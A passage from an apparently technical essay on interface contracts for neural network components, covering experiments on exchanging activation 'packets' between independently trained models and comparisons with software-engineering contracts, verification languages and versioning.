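| Anchored, with an exporter that mixes the coordinates | 0.995 | 0.002 |

A common exporter and a small packet were not enough. The choice of coordinates made little difference as long as all the models used the same ones, so Elhage and colleagues' rotations are harmless here. The contract's author can pick any rotation and publish it.

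However, the key-value test is quite easy. The anchor trains the packet to contain the value the query asks for, which is already the final answer. An anchored recipient only has to pass it on, so the 100% could mean little more than that the models agreed on how to label four answers.

### Information that arrives after the packet

Bagheri's next task rules this out by withholding part of the question from the donor. The donor receives a number s and a step r1, and has to communicate

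m = (s + r1) mod 4.

The recipient then receives another step, r2, and has to return (m + r2) mod 4. Suppose s = 3 and r1 = 2, so m = 1. If r2 is 3, the answer is 0. The donor cannot send this answer because it has no access to r2, and a guess would be right only 25% of the time.

Across 2,450 ordered pairs of models, recovery averaged 0.838 with the donor's packet and 0.049 with the altered one. The recipients were therefore computing with the donor's intermediate result, as the definition of consumer conformance describes.

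A larger version uses a packet of four vectors with 16 numbers each to store four keys and their continuous values. The donor sends the packet before the question about one of the keys arrives. The mean squared error was 0.0085 with the donor's packet and 0.2995 when the donor had stored a different value for that key. Thirty models trained later exchanged packets with the original thirty about equally well in both directions.

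### Components that did not exist yet

A contract should also work for components built after it is published. In one test, ten models learned to describe simple drawings of shapes, and another ten trained later from new random weights. Recovery was above 0.99 whether the older models sent packets to the newer ones or received packets from them.

A square looks the same after a quarter turn, so no producer can determine from the image which of four orientations the drawing program used. This was a problem for the wording of the contract, so Bagheri defined orientation only up to the symmetry of each shape. In general, a producer can conform only if its input determines the state the contract requires.

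Exchanging packets also worked between transformers and GRUs, a type of recurrent network. On average, recovery was higher with the donor's packet than with the altered one, by 0.832 from transformer to GRU and 0.790 from GRU to transformer. Smaller, one-layer GRUs often failed at the task, so testing their packets could not have shown much about the interface.

The most ambitious experiment used photographs from CIFAR-100. Ten networks of one common design, ResNet, formed the original group, and ten of a newer design, ConvNeXt, trained later. The packet had 128 numbers, from which a published decoder read 64. After the donor had processed the image, the recipient got an additional vector and had to calculate a number from the two. For tasks with continuous answers like this one, recovery is

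1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared right answers),

which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for a model that always returns zero.

Bagheri compared each recipient with an exact calculation from the donor's decoded state. The average shortfall was 0.0212 from ResNet to ConvNeXt and 0.0186 in the other direction. In both cases, the whole 95% interval was below the limit of 0.03 he had set in advance. But the limit applies to the average over 100 pairs, and the worst pair slightly exceeded it, at 0.0308. The limit also came from an earlier test within single models, so there is no reason to think that a loss of 0.03 would be acceptable in a real application.

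The advance planning was also imperfect. Bagheri amended the evaluation plan after examining one exploratory pair of models, which he then excluded, and some of the test images had appeared in his earlier work. He trained the final models only after finalising the amended plan, which gives some protection against choosing a favourable test. Writing the plan before seeing any results and using new images would have given more protection.

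### Replacement can help or hurt

The exact calculation uses the donor's own decoded state, so it mostly measures how well the recipient uses what it gets. If the donor misjudges the image, the reference is wrong too. Anyone replacing a producer also needs to know whether the system gets better or worse. Bagheri tested this with four new ResNets and four new ConvNeXts, comparing each recipient's result on a foreign packet with its result on its own packet, and later repeated the comparison with one network of each kind.

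| Packet from | Recipient | Recovery, eight models | Recovery, two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | ConvNeXt | 0.4846 | 0.4901 |
| ResNet | ConvNeXt | 0.3613 | 0.3389 |
| ResNet | ResNet | 0.3879 | 0.3507 |
| ConvNeXt | ResNet | 0.4726 | 0.4750 |

Recovery fell from 0.4846 to 0.3613 when ConvNeXts received ResNet packets, and rose from 0.3879 to 0.4726 when ResNets received ConvNeXt packets. Within each direction, all 16 pairs changed the same way. Bagheri says this comparison cannot separate the quality of the donor's information from the recipient's sensitivity. But in both directions, the result is close to what the donor achieves with its own packets and depends much less on the recipient. The simplest reading is that ConvNeXts produce better packets on this task and either type of network can use them.

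If that is right, the interface worked in both directions, even though performance fell in one. The last row is a small example of the upgrade that Bagheri wants contracts to allow. Performance should fall, as it does in the second row, if someone plugs in a worse part.

A contract that guarantees only a packet's format and meaning would allow both replacements. To exclude the bad one, the contract also needs to set a minimum accuracy for the producer. This minimum would be unnecessary under the strict definition of conformance, because a conforming producer never sends a packet for the wrong state. None of these networks comes close to meeting that definition, since their recoveries are below 0.5.

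### Where the packet leaves the network

The introduction described a packet address, "the output of block 2", that came from a two-block model and became unreliable in a four-block model. Donor and recipient were the same model, so different codes can't explain the failure. Block 2 completes the smaller model's computation on the query but is only halfway through the larger model's, so the larger model's state at that point is probably unfinished, and later blocks may still get information by other routes.

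The role-based name that fixed this, "the final state of the query", suggests that a contract should specify what must have happened before the packet leaves the producer. This role was easy to locate in Bagheri's models because the query's final state always comes from the last block. In the pretrained language models that Sudakov and colleagues compared, a layer in one model corresponded to a band of layers in another, and a role such as "after the model has identified the subject" might not have a single location.

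### What the contract leaves out

A contract also has to list what the packet stands for, and its author may forget something. Bagheri simulated this with four independent factors, each with four possible values, and an anchor that covered only some of them. The recipient was asked about one factor after the donor had sent the packet, so every model had to store all four to do well at its own task.

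| Factors in the contract | Accuracy on specified factors | Accuracy on omitted factors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | – | 24.8% |
| 1 of 4 | 96.0% | 24.8% |
| 3 of 4 | 95.3% | 25.6% |
| 4 of 4 | 99.2% | – |

Guessing gives 25%, so the recipients did no better than chance at reading omitted factors from foreign packets. Agreeing on three factors did not make the models agree on the fourth. The result was the same in four separate groups of models, which used different factors and placed them at different positions in the input. It also held when Bagheri scrambled the packets' coordinates with a fixed nonlinear function.

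The packets still contained the information the contract omitted, but each model encoded it in its own way. A probe trained on one model's packets could read all four factors from that model almost perfectly. When the contract specified three factors and this kind of probe was applied to another model's packets, it identified the specified factors correctly every time and the omitted one 25.3% of the time.

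This kind of gap is hard to notice because every model passes its own tests, the packets have the right format, and exchanges work for every question the contract covers. The problem appears only when someone connects two models and asks about the missing factor. It resembles the bank deposit whose contract doesn't state the currency unit, except that here the developers of both components might not know they had chosen a unit.

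Parnas wanted an interface to reveal as little as possible, and leaving a factor out of the contract hides it from other models. That is useful for details no consumer needs, but in this task every consumer might need any of the four factors, so the contract has to specify them all.

### Packets that decode alike

Even a complete list of meanings doesn't determine which packets are valid. In an earlier example, eight models, half of them trained with a different loss, exchanged packets without error but did worse on idealised packets, which contained a 1 for the right value and 0 for the others. The recipients may have depended on some property that packets from trained producers share.

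In the models that store four keys and values, the published decoder maps 16 numbers to 12. The part of each vector that doesn't affect the decoder's output accounts for only 1.49% of the average squared length. Bagheri changed only this part.

| Invisible part of the packet | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| As the donor sent it | 0.0085 |
| Taken from another donor's packet for the same fact | 0.0084 |
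| Removed | 0.0153 |
| Replaced with random numbers of the same total length | 0.0266 |

The decoded values changed by less than 0.00001 in every case. Swapping the invisible parts of two natural packets did no measurable harm, but removing the invisible part nearly doubled the error, and randomising that part tripled the error. The errors were still far below the 0.2995 measured for a packet with the wrong value, so the recipients still got most of the information.

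Given these results, a contract can handle the invisible part of a packet in two ways. It can accept every packet that decodes correctly, in which case recipients have to learn to ignore the invisible part, and adding random numbers to that part during training might teach them to. Or it can require correct decoding and also restrict the invisible part to what trained producers normally emit. Someone then has to describe that region, which brings the same difficulties that recorded activations cause in ordinary networks.

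Bagheri chooses neither option for these packets, so it is undecided whether the altered ones are valid and whether the recipients broke the contract. For the same reason, none of his experiments tests strong consumer conformance. They sample packets from trained donors, so they can establish success only on those samples.

In another control, Bagheri gave the consumers an exact 12-number description of each fact instead of a learned vector. Consumers trained on these descriptions had an error of 0.0003, about 1/29 of the error with learned packets. The comparison favours the descriptions because they contain no producer errors. Still, he agrees that an ordinary typed interface may be the better choice when someone can write the whole state in symbols. This is true of all his tasks, and it also makes anchoring possible, but nobody has a comparable list of states for a language model's activations.

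### Comparisons that are still missing

Nonlinear adapters can also make these small models compatible. On the task with four-number packets, an adapter fitted to each pair of models after training performed about as well as anchoring. But the adapter needs access to both models' activations, while a model can be trained to the published interface without any from the others.

The methods of Gygli and Biondi and their colleagues are closer to Bagheri's protocols because they also give future models a fixed target. Bagheri has not compared his protocols with such a method using the same supervision and information. In an exploratory test on CIFAR-100, he trained a consumer on one network's packets, then switched to packets from a newer network. The switch raised squared error by 0.131 in a system with a shared learned classifier and by an average of 0.026 in his own. But the shared-classifier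 system used packets twice as large and a consumer with about 50% more parameters, and it had only one pair of models, while his had three. He draws no conclusion about which method is better.

He also designed the interfaces, the training recipes and the tests himself. He trained the later models without using the earlier ones' weights or activations, but he knew how the earlier ones worked. Having an outside developer build a component from only the published document would better test whether the document contains everything a new component needs.

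## How neural contracts compare with software engineering practice

Software engineers already write contracts for the code around neural networks, but few have tried to write them for the activations inside the networks.

### Contracts for machine learning libraries

Most developers build networks by calling a library such as Keras or PyTorch. In *What Kinds of Contracts Do ML APIs Need?*, Khairunnesa, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) searched Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, for the contracts that these calls need. They took popular questions with an accepted answer and recorded a contract wherever the answer explained how to use a library function correctly. They found 413 contracts: 162 for TensorFlow, 122 for scikit-learn, 103 for Keras and 26 for PyTorch.

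The most common contracts restrict a single argument or fix the order of calls. For example, a program has to call fit, which trains a model, before it calls predict. Other contracts depend on the data. A Keras function that shrinks images has a setting for whether the colour channels come before or after the height and width, and this setting has to match the data. Both layouts have four dimensions, so counting dimensions won't reveal a wrong setting. Khairunnesa and colleagues point out that incorrect calls don't always cause a crash, and may only slow a program or invalidate its results. The study probably misses many of these silent failures, because developers don't post questions about problems they haven't noticed.

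In *Design by Contract for Deep Learning APIs*, Ahmed, Imtiaz and colleagues (2023) present DL Contract, a system that adds contracts to Keras to catch some silent failures. Their opening example is a digit classifier with three mistakes: the wrong function in the last layer, the wrong loss, and unscaled pixel values. Keras trains it without an error message, but it reaches only 9.78% accuracy, about as good as guessing, while a correct version reaches about 99%.

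An ordinary software contract covers the arguments and return value of one call. But the right loss function depends on the last layer, which the developer created in an earlier call. DL Contract therefore allows conditions on the model's structure, the training data and how training progresses. The table lists the 15 sample contracts and the number of violations they found in 272 faulty programs.

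| Contract | What it requires | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Data scaling | largest minus smallest value is at most 2 | 11 |
| Last layer and loss (four contracts) | a pair that suits the task, such as softmax and categorical cross-entropy for three or more classes | 35 |
| Hidden layers | a nonlinear function | 6 |
| Learning rate | between 0.0000007 and 0.01 | 4 |
| Dropout | a rate within a limit of 0.5 | 5 |
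| Overfitting | loss on held-out data doesn't rise while training loss falls | 1 |
| Validation accuracy | below 95%, and within 5 points of training accuracy | 5 |
| Inactive ReLUs | a limited share of zero gradients | 73 |
| Vanishing gradients | gradients above a minimum | 121 |
| Exploding gradients | gradients below a maximum | 70 |
| Oscillating loss | limited swings in accuracy | 6 |
| Slow convergence | a minimum gain in accuracy | 137 |

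The programs came from four earlier studies of debugging tools, which also supplied 257 correct programs.

| Source of the programs | Faulty programs caught | False alarms on correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| AutoTrainer | 195 of 203 | 3 of 188 |
| DeepLocalize | 39 of 41 | 10 of 41 |
| NeuraLint | 13 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| UMLAUT | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Total | 259 of 272 | 18 of 257 |

The totals depend heavily on AutoTrainer, whose programs have five kinds of training problem that five of the contracts target directly. In the other three sources, 15 of 69 correct programs (22%) set off a false alarm. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the false alarms mainly to randomness in training. Their headline figure for the running time added by checking is about 15%, but the increase for individual programs ranges from 1% for some that train for over 20 minutes to 81% for one that finishes in under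 three seconds. Developers can switch the checks off once a program works.

In a study with 20 participants, mostly doctoral students, nobody found any of three planted bugs using ordinary Keras. With DL Contract, the participants could find and fix the bugs by following the error messages, which include suggested repairs.

These contracts are closer to expert advice than to the contract for deposit. A learning rate of 0.02 isn't an error the way a negative deposit is, and a good model may well exceed 95% validation accuracy. The overfitting check raises an alarm after one round where held-out loss rises and training loss doesn't, which can happen in healthy training. The contracts concern how to build and train a network, so a network that passes all 15 can still get any particular input wrong.

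### Working backwards from the output

In *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment*, Ahmed, Gao and Rajan (2024) try to calculate a trained network's precondition from its weights. Their tool, DeepInfer, is based on Edsger Dijkstra's idea of a weakest precondition, the least restrictive condition that guarantees a given postcondition. For example, if `deposit` must leave the balance at 0 or more, the weakest precondition is that the old balance plus `sum` is at least 0.

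DeepInfer starts from a condition on the network's output and works out what input the last layer must receive to meet it. That requirement becomes the postcondition of the previous layer, and the process repeats back to the input data. For example, if a single layer computes y = sigmoid(x1 − x2), where the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and y must be at least 0.95, then x1 − x2 must be at least about 2.94.

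1. Undo the sigmoid. It returns at least 0.95 exactly when its input is at least ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94.
2. The weakest precondition is therefore x1 − x2 ≥ 2.94.

This condition constrains the two inputs jointly, and such conditions quickly become unmanageable as layers are added. DeepInfer instead multiplies by a least-squares inverse of the weights, which gives a separate bound for each input. The weights here are 1 and −1, their inverse is (0.5, −0.5), and the bounds are x1 ≥ 1.47 and x2 ≥ −1.47.

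These bounds don't guarantee the required output, since the input (2, 5) satisfies both but the layer returns 0.05. They also aren't the weakest precondition, since the input (1, −3) violates the first but the layer returns 0.98. Like the boxes around recorded activations, separate bounds can't express a relationship between two numbers.

DeepInfer treats a violated bound as a warning. It compares how often each feature violates its bound with the average on validation data, then labels a prediction correct, incorrect or uncertain. Ahmed and colleagues tested it on 29 small networks and four datasets of tabular data, such as medical records and credit applications. They report a recall of 0.98 for the more accurate networks, meaning that DeepInfer labeled 98% of the correct predictions as correct.

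However, a tool that endorsed everything would score 100%. DeepInfer endorsed all 153 predictions of one diabetes model, although 54 were wrong. In the combined detailed results for all 29 networks, it flagged 12% of the wrong predictions and 14% of the correct ones. It did better on two of the house-price models, where it flagged 12% of the wrong predictions and 1% of the correct ones, but overall there is little sign that it can distinguish wrong predictions from correct ones.

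The paper also reports a correlation of 0.88 between violated bounds and wrong predictions, but this seems to come from pooling datasets of very different sizes. The bank data has 2,116 test cases with 28 features each, and the diabetes data has 153 cases with eight, so the bank models have far more violations and errors whether or not the two are related.

### Specifications in metres

Verifiers can calculate exact conditions for small networks, but someone has to write the conditions in a formal language. The usual one is VNN-LIB, in which the user gives a precondition on a network's inputs and a postcondition on its outputs. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe its limits as of January 2025:

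- It can't refer to hidden neurons. Anyone who wants a contract at layer 5 has to cut the network into two files there.
- It covers one network at a time, so it can't express that a new encoder agrees with the old one. This is why Hadad and colleagues had to join two networks into one.
- It has no formally defined meaning, so nobody can prove that a tool interprets a specification correctly.
- It is very long-winded. A robustness condition that takes one line of mathematics takes a couple of thousand lines for a network that classifies small images.

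Developers often write a property separately for training and for verification, and the two versions can be inconsistent. Cordeiro and colleagues want developers to write each property once, in a single language that software then translates for both uses.

One such language is Vehicle. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, illustrate it with a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, with a crosswind. A network receives the current and previous sensor readings of the car's distance from the centre line, and returns a change in sideways speed. The sensor may be off by 0.25 metres. The proof that the car stays on the road needs the network to satisfy one condition. Whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre,

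−1.25 < output + 2 · current − previous < 1.25.

But the network never receives metres. An earlier step rescales the range from −4 to 4 into the range from 0 to 1, so 3.25 metres becomes 7.25/8 = 0.90625. In the network's own inputs, x0 for the current reading and x1 for the previous one, the condition is

2.75 < output + 16 · x0 − 8 · x1 < 5.25.

A road engineer could check the first version but would struggle with the second. In Vehicle, the engineer writes only the first version. From it, the compiler produces the second version for the verifier, a loss function for training, and a statement for the program used to prove the rest of the system correct. Vehicle's types also record the dimensions of every array, so the compiler rejects a specification whose dimensions don't match.

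This solves the problem of the deposit in euros, because a known formula connects metres to the network's inputs. A hidden layer has no such formula, so someone would have to supply a map from activations to meanings. Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that such a map proves little if its author can choose it freely.

### Separate development and information hiding

Two software teams can work independently because the compiler rejects many calls that don't match a module's interface, and because the programming language can make a module's data private. Neural components have neither safeguard by default. A layer accepts any vector of the right length, and every later layer of a transformer can read the whole residual stream.

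With better tools, designers can bring a good part of software engineering practice to neural networks. A narrow packet limits what the receiving part can read, and Friedman and colleagues' transformers read only named variables. Bagheri's later models worked with earlier ones they had never trained with, so separate development is possible. But limited access and separate development both require someone to list what must cross the interface, and a better compiler would not provide that list for the middle of a general language model.

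### Substitution

Liskov and Wing's *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (1994) gave programmers the standard rule for replacing one type of object with another: anything provable about the original type must also hold for the replacement. The rule suits code that either meets its contract or doesn't. Trained components are nearly always wrong on some inputs, so developers compare their average accuracy instead, but a replacement can match the original's average and still fail on inputs the original handled correctly.

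Suppose an image encoder is 90% accurate on photographs taken both by day and by night, and a new one is 99% accurate by day and 79% by night. If 80% of the test photographs were taken by day, the new encoder scores 0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 79 = 95%. It therefore meets a contract that requires 90% accuracy on this test set, but for a customer who works only at night, accuracy falls from 90% to 79%.

A contract could require 90% accuracy by day and by night separately, which helps with the differences its author thought of. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend writing the assumed conditions into the contract, including sensor quality, environmental conditions such as weather, and the kinds of situation the system is meant for. Their paper is a research agenda for vehicles, drones and robots, and reports no experiments.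 They argue that engineers may not need to verify the whole system again after an update if the new component meets the same contracts and its outputs keep their meaning.

How closely neural contracts can follow software practice depends on whether anyone can define the right answer. In the car example, the requirement is a formula, and a verifier can check a replacement against it. Nobody has a formula over pixels for "this is a pedestrian", so even with faster verifiers, a replacement perception network can only be tested on labelled examples.

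### Blame

Meyer's rules can easily assign blame to the wrong party in DL Contract. A vanishing gradient violates a postcondition of fit, which would make Keras responsible. But Ahmed and colleagues note that the cause may be a function the user chose for a hidden layer, and their error messages address the user. The contract detects the fault but misassigns it because the precondition that should cover the user's choice is missing or too weak.

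When components were trained together, it may be impossible to say which one is at fault for a failure until someone publishes a convention. For example, Producer C from the one-bit example writes −1 for a 1, and when it is paired with a consumer that reverses the sign, the two together are always right. If C then fails with a different consumer, flipping the sign on either side would repair the system. Only a written convention for the sign makes one of the components wrong, and such a convention is easy to write.

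Blame is harder to assign under accuracy contracts. If producer and consumer may each be wrong on 5% of cases, a single wrong answer doesn't show that either has broken its contract, so blame can only be based on a component's record over many cases. Distinguishing an error rate of 6% from the permitted 5%, with a margin of two standard errors, takes about 1,900 labelled cases. An engineer investigating one crash doesn't have that many, and no tool can derive a guarantee about a single case from a contract about averages.

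### Versions and unpromised behaviour

Software projects commonly change the first part of a version number to warn users that existing calls may stop working. They assume that rebuilding the same code gives a program with the same interface. But retraining a network from a different random start can completely change how it encodes information internally, as happened with Bagheri's unanchored models.

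The contract needs a version number separate from the component's. Zheng and colleagues also want versioned contracts, but theirs change along with the model, its training data and the evidence from its use. That makes sense for a safety record but is awkward for reuse, because a developer elsewhere needs the interface to stay the same while the models change. One solution is to reserve space in advance, as Biondi and colleagues do when they keep unused directions for future classes. Programmers reserve unused fields in a file format for the same reason. Good versioning is possible for trained components, and it is missing mostly because developers are not in the habit of doing it.

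Version numbers cover only what the contract specifies, but users come to depend on more than that. According to Hyrum's law, named after the engineer Hyrum Wright, with enough users somebody will depend on every observable behaviour of a system, whatever its documentation says. The designers of the programming language Go guarded against this by deliberately varying the order in which a program lists the entries of a table, so that nobody can rely on an order the language doesn't guarantee.

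A trained consumer is more likely than a programmer to depend on unpromised behaviour, because training reinforces reliance on any pattern in the packet that lowers the loss, including patterns no person would notice. Bagheri's recipients, for example, relied on a part of the packet that the published decoder ignores. The equivalent of Go's remedy would be to randomise that part during training, but this works only for parts that someone knows the contract doesn't specify. Software has never solved this problem either, though it is less severe there.

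### "Changing anything changes everything"

The classic objection to neural contracts is that machine learning mixes its inputs so thoroughly that no part can be improved in isolation. Sculley and colleagues at Google (2015) make this argument in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* and sum it up as "changing anything changes everything".

For example, suppose a model takes input from two sensors that measure the same distance with independent errors, each of variance 1. The best estimate is a plain average, which has an error variance of 0.5. Someone then replaces the first sensor with a better one whose error has variance 0.25.

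| What happens to the model | Weight on sensor 1 | Weight on sensor 2 | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| New sensor, model retrained | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| New sensor, model left alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3125 |

Retraining changes the weight on the second sensor, even though that sensor is the same. If the model stays fixed, the estimate still improves, but by less than it would with retraining. A fixed interface therefore keeps the parts independent but loses some accuracy. LegoNN's readable packets also lost a little accuracy.

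Improving a part can even make the result worse. Suppose the first sensor always read 1 metre too far, and the model learned to subtract 0.5 metres from the average to compensate. Replacing the sensor with an accurate one would then make every estimate 0.5 metres too short. A contract that required the sensor's errors to average zero would have exposed the bad sensor before the model learned to correct for it.

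Later work supports the objection for networks that weren't designed to have separable parts. Attention layers can compensate for each other, and Zhang and Xin's translated activations ruined the receiving model. But LegoNN's encoders were nearly interchangeable when trained with an extra loss for the interface, and useless to each other's decoders without it. Entanglement on this scale therefore depends on whether training held the interface fixed, and isn't an unavoidable result of learning. The experiments that avoided it are small or use interfaces that people already knew how to describe, so they don't show that the same approach would work for the internal layers of a large language model.

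### Inside the model or only at its edges

Zheng and colleagues argue for placing contracts at the boundary of a model. Safety requirements concern objects, distances and rules of the road, none of which is visible in a single activation, and large models are too big to verify as a whole. They propose that the network translate its observations into an explicit description of the scene, and that the contract apply to that description. An entry for a pedestrian should include supporting evidence, a position and time, an uncertainty estimate and the conditions in which the detector is reliable. The network must also be able to output "unknown".

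Engineers can combine a contract with a design called Simplex. A learned controller normally drives the system while a monitor checks the contract's conditions. If a condition fails, a simpler controller that engineers have proved safe takes over, such as one that only brakes. No one needs to know how the learned controller works, and developers can replace it as a whole.

The weakness is that the monitor depends on the network's own description. If the network misses a pedestrian, the description contains no pedestrian, and a check that every pedestrian is at a safe distance will pass. Zheng and colleagues warn against treating the description as the truth, because it can have the right format and still be wrong. A contract at the boundary also can't show which part of the network failed, so a developer may have to retrain everything to repair the fault.

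Schwalbe and Schels (2020) made an early case for contracts inside the model in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*. They wrote for the car industry, whose safety standard, ISO 26262, assumes software that engineers can inspect part by part. They proposed finding outputs inside a trained network that match human concepts, pruning weak connections, and cutting the network at those outputs. Engineers could then check each piece separately and test rules such as "a head usually belongs to a pedestrian" on the concepts between the pieces.

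They tested only the first step, training a small detector to locate the digit 3 from the activations of a middle layer in a traffic-sign classifier with 98.2% accuracy. In their best setup, the overlap between the area it marked and the true area was 47% of the two areas combined. This suggests that the layer contains information about the digit, but the detector's output is far from reliable enough for another component to use. Gopinath and colleagues' split proof is better evidence that an internal contract can speed up checking, although that contract would be of little use to a person.

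Ahmed and colleagues also plan to write contracts for the behaviour of modules cut from a network. For class modules such as Pan and Rajan's, these contracts would look like those for whole models.

For a network that already exists, a contract that someone has to rely on is better placed at the network's boundary than inside it. People can state the terms there in metres or objects, and the contract still applies when the model inside changes. Internal conditions are still useful for finding faults and splitting proofs, but they can't be relied on to hold after retraining. Before a network is trained, its designers can put a boundary wherever they can specify what crosses it, as LegoNN's designers did in the middle of a translation system.
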